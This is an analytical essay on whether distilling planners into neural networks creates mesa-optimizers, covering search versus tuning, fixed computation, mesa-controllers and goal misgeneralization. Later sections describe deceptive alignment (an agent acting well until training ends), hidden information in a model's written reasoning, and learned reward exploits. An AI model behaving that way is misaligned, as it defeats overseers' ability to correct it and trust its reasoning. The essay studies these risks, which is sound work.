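The model's least realistic assumption is that each task needs a completely different policy. Suppose instead that 10% of the tuning helps in every task and the rest helps in only one. Tuning then contributes

$$\big(P-f(x)\big)\left(0.1+\frac{0.9}{N}\right)$$

bits per task. With 100 tasks, the best *x* falls from 31.6 to 4.6, and search supplies only 4% of the total. Adding more tasks hardly changes this, because the second factor never falls below 0.1. Even with infinitely many tasks, the best *x* is 5, the same as for ten unrelated tasks. If only 1% of the tuning carries over, however, search still supplies about three quarters of the bits with 100 tasks.

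A large number of situations is therefore not enough to favor search. The toy steering problem has infinitely many states, but one formula covers all of them between the limits. Almost every chess game reaches a position missing from the training data, yet networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations solve most puzzles, so chess positions must have a lot in common too. Stockfish still plays much better than these networks. Some of that difference may come from positions where general patterns don't help and only calculation does. The modified formula leaves out such positions because it treats all bits as interchangeable.

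The model also assumes that training can reach the best solution. A search may be useless until most of its parts work, since generating options doesn't help much without a way to evaluate them. If these parts add a fixed 30 bits, the best search for ten tasks gives a total of 99.5, slightly worse than no search. For 100 tasks, a search would still be well worth building. But gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and can get stuck if the intermediate stages don't improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability.

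The Sokoban agent suggests how training might get around it. Filters that extend a route by one square are useful even without competition between routes, and filters that suppress the weaker route can improve the result later. Nobody has traced this order of development in the agent.

### What changes when a network copies a planner

In distillation, training rewards the student for matching the planner. The penalty for driving off the track or losing a game affects the student only through the planner's choices. A student that perfectly minimized the planner's cost function could have a higher training loss than one that copied the planner's mistakes. In the MPPI example at the start, the planner steered by 0.25. If the best command were 0.20, a student that found it would have a squared error of 0.0025, and one that copied the planner would have none. Training on these targets favors internal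 search only if searching is a good way to predict what the planner will do.

There is some reason to think a distilled planner is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict people could encourage mesa-optimization, because people often optimize and the network could reuse its model of their reasoning to do some optimizing of its own. A planner's choices come directly from a search, so the same argument should apply at least as well to a network trained to predict them.

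The planner's labels also make search less necessary, because each one contains an answer the planner has already worked out. Increasing *P* is one way to represent this in the toy model. With *P* at 10,000 and 100 tasks, the best *x* is 50, tuning supplies another 75 bits, and the share from search falls from 100% to 40%. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether copying a planner encourages search. The proposed experiment with two Sokoban agents, one trained to copy a planner and one trained without a planner, would be more informative.

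### Does keeping the planner help?

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest writing the search into the system by hand as a possible remedy. If Monte Carlo tree search already compares moves, doing so within the network as well would improve performance less. This makes sense when training scores the complete system. The single-step MPPI controller in the section on MPC is trained this way, since training adjusts the planner's settings according to how well the planner then performs.

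Imitation loss scores the student's own output rather than the move it would play with the planner's help. Suppose a planner examines moves A and B and always finds that A is better. One student gives A a probability of 40%, and another gives it 90%. With the planner running, both systems play A. But the imitation loss, −log π(A), is 0.92 for the first student and 0.11 for the second, so training pushes the first student toward choosing A without the planner.

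The distillation loss does not depend on whether the planner is kept after training. If two teams train the same network on the same recorded searches and only one keeps the planner, their students have identical weights, and so the same internal search, if any. Keeping the planner may improve the system's actions, but it can't remove a mesa-optimizer that training has already produced.

The planner can influence what the student learns through the training data. In expert iteration, each student strengthens the next search, which may then produce targets that are harder to predict with simple rules. This would put more pressure on the student to learn to search internally. In practice, that pressure can be weak. In one AlphaZero experiment described earlier, the complete system played optimally, but its network alone played considerably worse.

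Designers who want the remedy to work could therefore train the network only to predict the consequences of actions, as in LeWorldModel, and leave the planner to choose the action. The network would then have no policy to improve, and training would no longer reward it for choosing good actions. It could still contain optimization if prediction required it.

### Search competes with other uses of computation

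*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) rejects the inference that a preference for compact solutions favors search. The usual measure of a program's complexity is its length, which ignores running time. An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is tiny, but a list of ten different items takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles.

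A neural network usually has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Vendrov imagines one with 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within these limits. Computation used to compare plans is not available for better rules. Training would therefore favor a search only if it improved the output, and being short to describe would give the search little advantage.

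The small network that controls the two masses fits this account, since it is compact without being an obvious candidate for search.

Vendrov allows for exceptions. Randomized mazes may offer so few shortcuts that search takes no more computation than any other method, and the preference for simplicity could then decide the outcome. Sokoban is much like such mazes, so on this view the competing routes in its agent are less surprising than they would be in an easier task. Vendrov also notes that evolution had to specify the human brain through a much smaller genome, which favors short descriptions. Training acts directly on a network's weights, although future methods might introduce a similar bottleneck.

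One objection in the comments is that a network could use learned rules to suggest a few good options and then run a short search over them. Vendrov agrees this is possible but considers such a network only slightly search-like, because the rules supply most of the optimization. For example, choosing one of 32 legal chess moves takes five bits. If rules narrow the choice to four moves, they supply three bits and the search supplies two. AlphaZero's planner also depends heavily on its network's suggestions, so a search that supplies a small share of the optimization can still affect playing strength.

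Another objection concerns the meaning of "search". Vendrov uses it to mean a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, uses it to mean a general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, perhaps by breaking the problem into subproblems and evaluating very few complete plans. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) argues that training may favor such methods because some rules of thumb help with many kinds of problem and a search can call smaller searches of the same kind.

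Under Vendrov's definition, researchers should look for several candidates and a comparison between them. Under Wentworth's, they should test whether the network can use the same machinery for new objectives. The Sokoban agent's filters find routes between boxes and targets in levels it has never seen, but researchers have not shown that the filters can solve other kinds of problems. Most distilled policies have no input for a new objective, so researchers would have to change the network's internals to run this test.

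The argument about fixed computation is also weaker for language models that write out their reasoning. They can write more before answering a difficult question, so extra search doesn't have to displace other computation within a single pass. Training on search traces directly encourages models to search this way.

### The limits of a single pass

Conjecture's essay on direct and amortized optimization describes mesa-optimization as the possibility that a direct optimizer forms inside an amortized one. According to the essay, the main obstacle is probably the network's architecture. A typical network has a fixed number of layers, no loops, and no way to open new branches as a tree search does, so a powerful search would be hard to fit inside it.

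Critics of the essay reply that nobody knows which architectures a direct optimizer needs, and that networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions. Later experiments partly support both sides. The Sokoban ResNet formed plans in a single pass, but the recurrent agent did better on harder levels and benefited from extra time. A fixed number of layers therefore seems to limit the length of a search without ruling out a short one.

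The essay also considers optimizers that form across several passes. A language model can continue a search in the text it writes, and Conjecture warns that the model could hide extra information there for later use. Nobody has shown that the maze models trained on mismatched traces hid information this way, but their results already show that readable text is a poor guide to the computation behind it.

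Planners are often distilled to make them faster. Hubinger and colleagues expect a limit on computing time to discourage internal search, but also to make any search that does form use a proxy, meaning a simpler objective that usually correlates with the real one. For example, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who had to work out how a stubbed toe would affect its chances of reproducing twenty years later would need far more computation than one who simply disliked pain.

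The weight of 1.618 in the steering problem is a precomputed proxy of this kind, because it stands in for the cost of an unlimited number of future steps. If the motor weakens or the action reaches its limits, the one-step planner still minimizes its cost correctly, but doing so no longer gives the best long-term plan.

### Pursuing an objective without search

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. Selection generates options, evaluates them and keeps a good one, as gradient descent and tree search do. Control acts on the world along a single path and responds to what happens, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does. The two often occur together, as when a chess program controls the course of a game by selecting among simulated continuations. Distillation uses selection during training to produce a controller that may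 contain no selection.

The definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only systems that perform selection internally. Demski doubts this is the right boundary. A guided missile can track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. The definition excludes such a missile, even though it pursues an objective effectively.

The steering problem can illustrate such a system. If the planner's weight on distance is *w* and the motor's strength is *b*, so that *x*′ = *x* + *bu*, the best action within the limits is

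$$u=-\frac{wb}{1+wb^2}\,x$$

With *w* at 1.618, this formula gives the same answers as the planner for both the original and the weakened motor. A network that stored *w* and *b* separately and combined them this way would have an explicit objective and a model of its motor, but it would never compare two actions. If it measured a change in *b*, it could adapt at once.

In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search to memorized answers. The same steering problem can be solved at any point on this continuum.

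| Kind of method | Version for the steering problem |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Score 2,001 evenly spaced actions and take the best |
| Search with rules of thumb | Use the cross-entropy method |
| Iteration that exploits the problem's structure | Repeatedly replace *u* with 0.476*u* − 0.324*x* |
| Direct calculation | Put *w*, *b* and *x* into the formula above |
| Decision tree | Find the region that contains *x* and apply its stored rule |
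| Lookup table | Round *x* and read off a stored action |

All six methods can produce nearly the same actions. Demski therefore proposes a broader category, the mesa-controller, which includes any learned strategy that steers effectively towards an objective, with or without search. A controller and a searcher that pursue a harmful objective equally effectively are equally worrying.

Demski reports an objection from Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, that this category would include every highly competent policy. In response, Demski excludes completely short-sighted systems, such as one that answers each question without regard to later effects, but leaves the exact boundary open. Distilled planners make that boundary hard to draw because behaviour cloning scores each action separately, without requiring the student to account for later effects, yet the planner chose those actions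 for their later effects. A student that copies them can therefore still steer towards a distant goal.

Wentworth makes a related distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). Suppose we want to find the heaviest of the rocks in a pile that weigh no more than a reference weight. We could compare the real rocks on a balance, which is a search in the territory. We could also weigh them all, enter the results in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons there, which is a search in a map. MPPI and PI² differ in a similar way, since MPPI simulates its samples and PI² tries them out on the robot.

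The distinction separates two behaviours that can both look like search. The network that slid a peg along a surface until it found the slot was searching in the territory. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer would compare possibilities internally before moving. Wentworth adds that a map, once made, can serve many purposes. The spreadsheet could also identify the lightest rock, and a planner's world model can serve a new goal. A student that has learned only actions for one goal has lost that flexibility, but a student with its own map might keep it.

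### Reading and changing the objective

A student with no internal search may have no separate objective to read or edit, as in the two-unit steering network. A controller that used the formula with separate *w* and *b* would be easier to change if its designers could find *w* among its weights.

Demski suggests that this separation may matter more for safety than search does. A network that represents its objective separately can combine that objective with new knowledge of the world and keep pursuing it in many situations. A network that doesn't might learn a bad habit from training, but there is less reason to expect its other habits to serve the same unwanted goal.

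If the student does search, researchers would want to find its objective and compare it with the planner's. Correct behaviour in training doesn't show that the two objectives match, because different objectives can lead to the same actions. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds after it is pressed. If nothing else can light the lamp, an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light. A student that copied a planner for this task could learn either objective or no objective at all.

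Current tools don't let researchers replace the objective of a complete search. Researchers have edited the Sokoban agent's planned routes and made the T82 chess network less cautious, but changing a plan or a preference among moves is easier. In the Sokoban agent, it isn't clear what the objective would be.

Keeping the planner doesn't always solve the problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that with hand-written search, designers can specify the objective or train it directly, but a learned objective may still be wrong outside the training data. TD-MPC2's code shows exactly how its planner compares plans, but most of each plan's score comes from a learned value function.

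### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red, then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Their example shows how an agent can remain capable while pursuing the wrong goal. We can extend it to a planner and two possible students, assuming that the planner can recognize blue doors and has an accurate map.

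| System | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that searches for a door | Blue door | Blue door |
| Student with memorized turns and a preference for red | Red object | Probably gets lost |
| Student that searches for red things | Red object | Red object |

Both students have learned the wrong goal, but the one that searches can pursue it in more places. This is the main reason to worry more about internal search than about poor generalization. The formula-based steering controller has similar flexibility without search. If its target were wrong, it would steer to the wrong place with any motor whose strength it could measure.

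Conjecture reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting direct and amortized optimization. The safety of a direct optimizer depends almost entirely on its objective. With an amortized optimizer, designers can also control the training data, and Conjecture expects its behaviour to be easier to predict before deployment.

Several replies question this reassurance. Performance on familiar data may improve smoothly and still be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. Modelling a set of examples is also not harmless in itself, since the examples can come from a dangerous process. With enough data, an amortized optimizer could learn any bad solution that a direct optimizer would find, and removing those solutions from the data might be as hard as preventing the search from finding them. Distillation is close to this case because the planner, a direct optimizer, generates the training data.

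The robot experiments by Goh and colleagues (2026) show that the contrast also depends on the planner's model. When the robots were disturbed, the cloned student's score fell by 35% and the planner's by 25%. The planner's search relied on a learned model that was also operating in unfamiliar conditions.

Vendrov thinks AlphaZero's policy network probably doesn't search, but might go wrong in similar ways to a system that does, because it learned to imitate the results of a search. For example, if a planner has learned to exploit an error in its reward, the student can learn the exploit as a habit and repeat it in similar situations without working out why it scores well.

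Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a more extreme failure, which they call deceptive alignment. In their example, training rewards an agent for going to corner A of a grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B. Training can change the agent only after the first and second of five rounds. If the agent goes to B immediately, training changes its objective and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that understood this would behave well until training ended.

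Deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond a single round, knowledge of the training process, and an expectation that training will stop changing the agent. A steering or chess network receives only sensor readings or a board position, so it has little opportunity to learn about its own training. Language models read text that can contain such information, so the concern is more relevant to them. The experiments on distilling search into language models did not test for deceptive alignment.

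### What removing the planner removes

*Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions about an outcome from behaviour selected because it achieves that outcome. Predictions guide a planner's actions, but a distilled policy's actions may only have been selected, because the planner made the predictions and training then selected weights that reproduce its choices. The selected behaviour remains after the planner is turned off and its predictions stop.

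Suppose a driving planner's objective is to minimize lap time, with no penalty for damaging the grass beside the track. The planner cuts across the grass at every corner, and the distilled policy learns to do the same. Adding one term to the objective would correct the planner on the next lap, but the distilled policy would need retraining or a separate controller to keep it off the grass.

Removing the planner eliminates one source of new behaviour. Given ten times as many samples, the planner may find a plan that exploits the forgotten term in a way nobody has seen before. A student that runs once and has no internal search can't use extra time this way. Its worst actions may still be harmful, but they depend on what it learned and how it generalizes.

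Direct and amortized optimization can also exploit a flawed objective to different degrees. A reply to Conjecture's essay compares two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. One generates many answers and returns the highest-scoring one, while the other trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers on its first try. Both can raise the score while the answers get worse, but this over-optimization follows a different mathematical pattern in each. Results for a planner therefore may not hold for its student, even when the two share an objective.

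If the student has learned to search, it will keep searching after the planner is removed, but without the planner's readable code and possibly with a different objective. Engineers can check the student by running the original planner on a sample of the student's decisions, scoring both actions under the same cost function, and looking at the cases where the two differ most. This test can find mistakes that the planner avoids, but not errors in a cost function or world model that both systems share.
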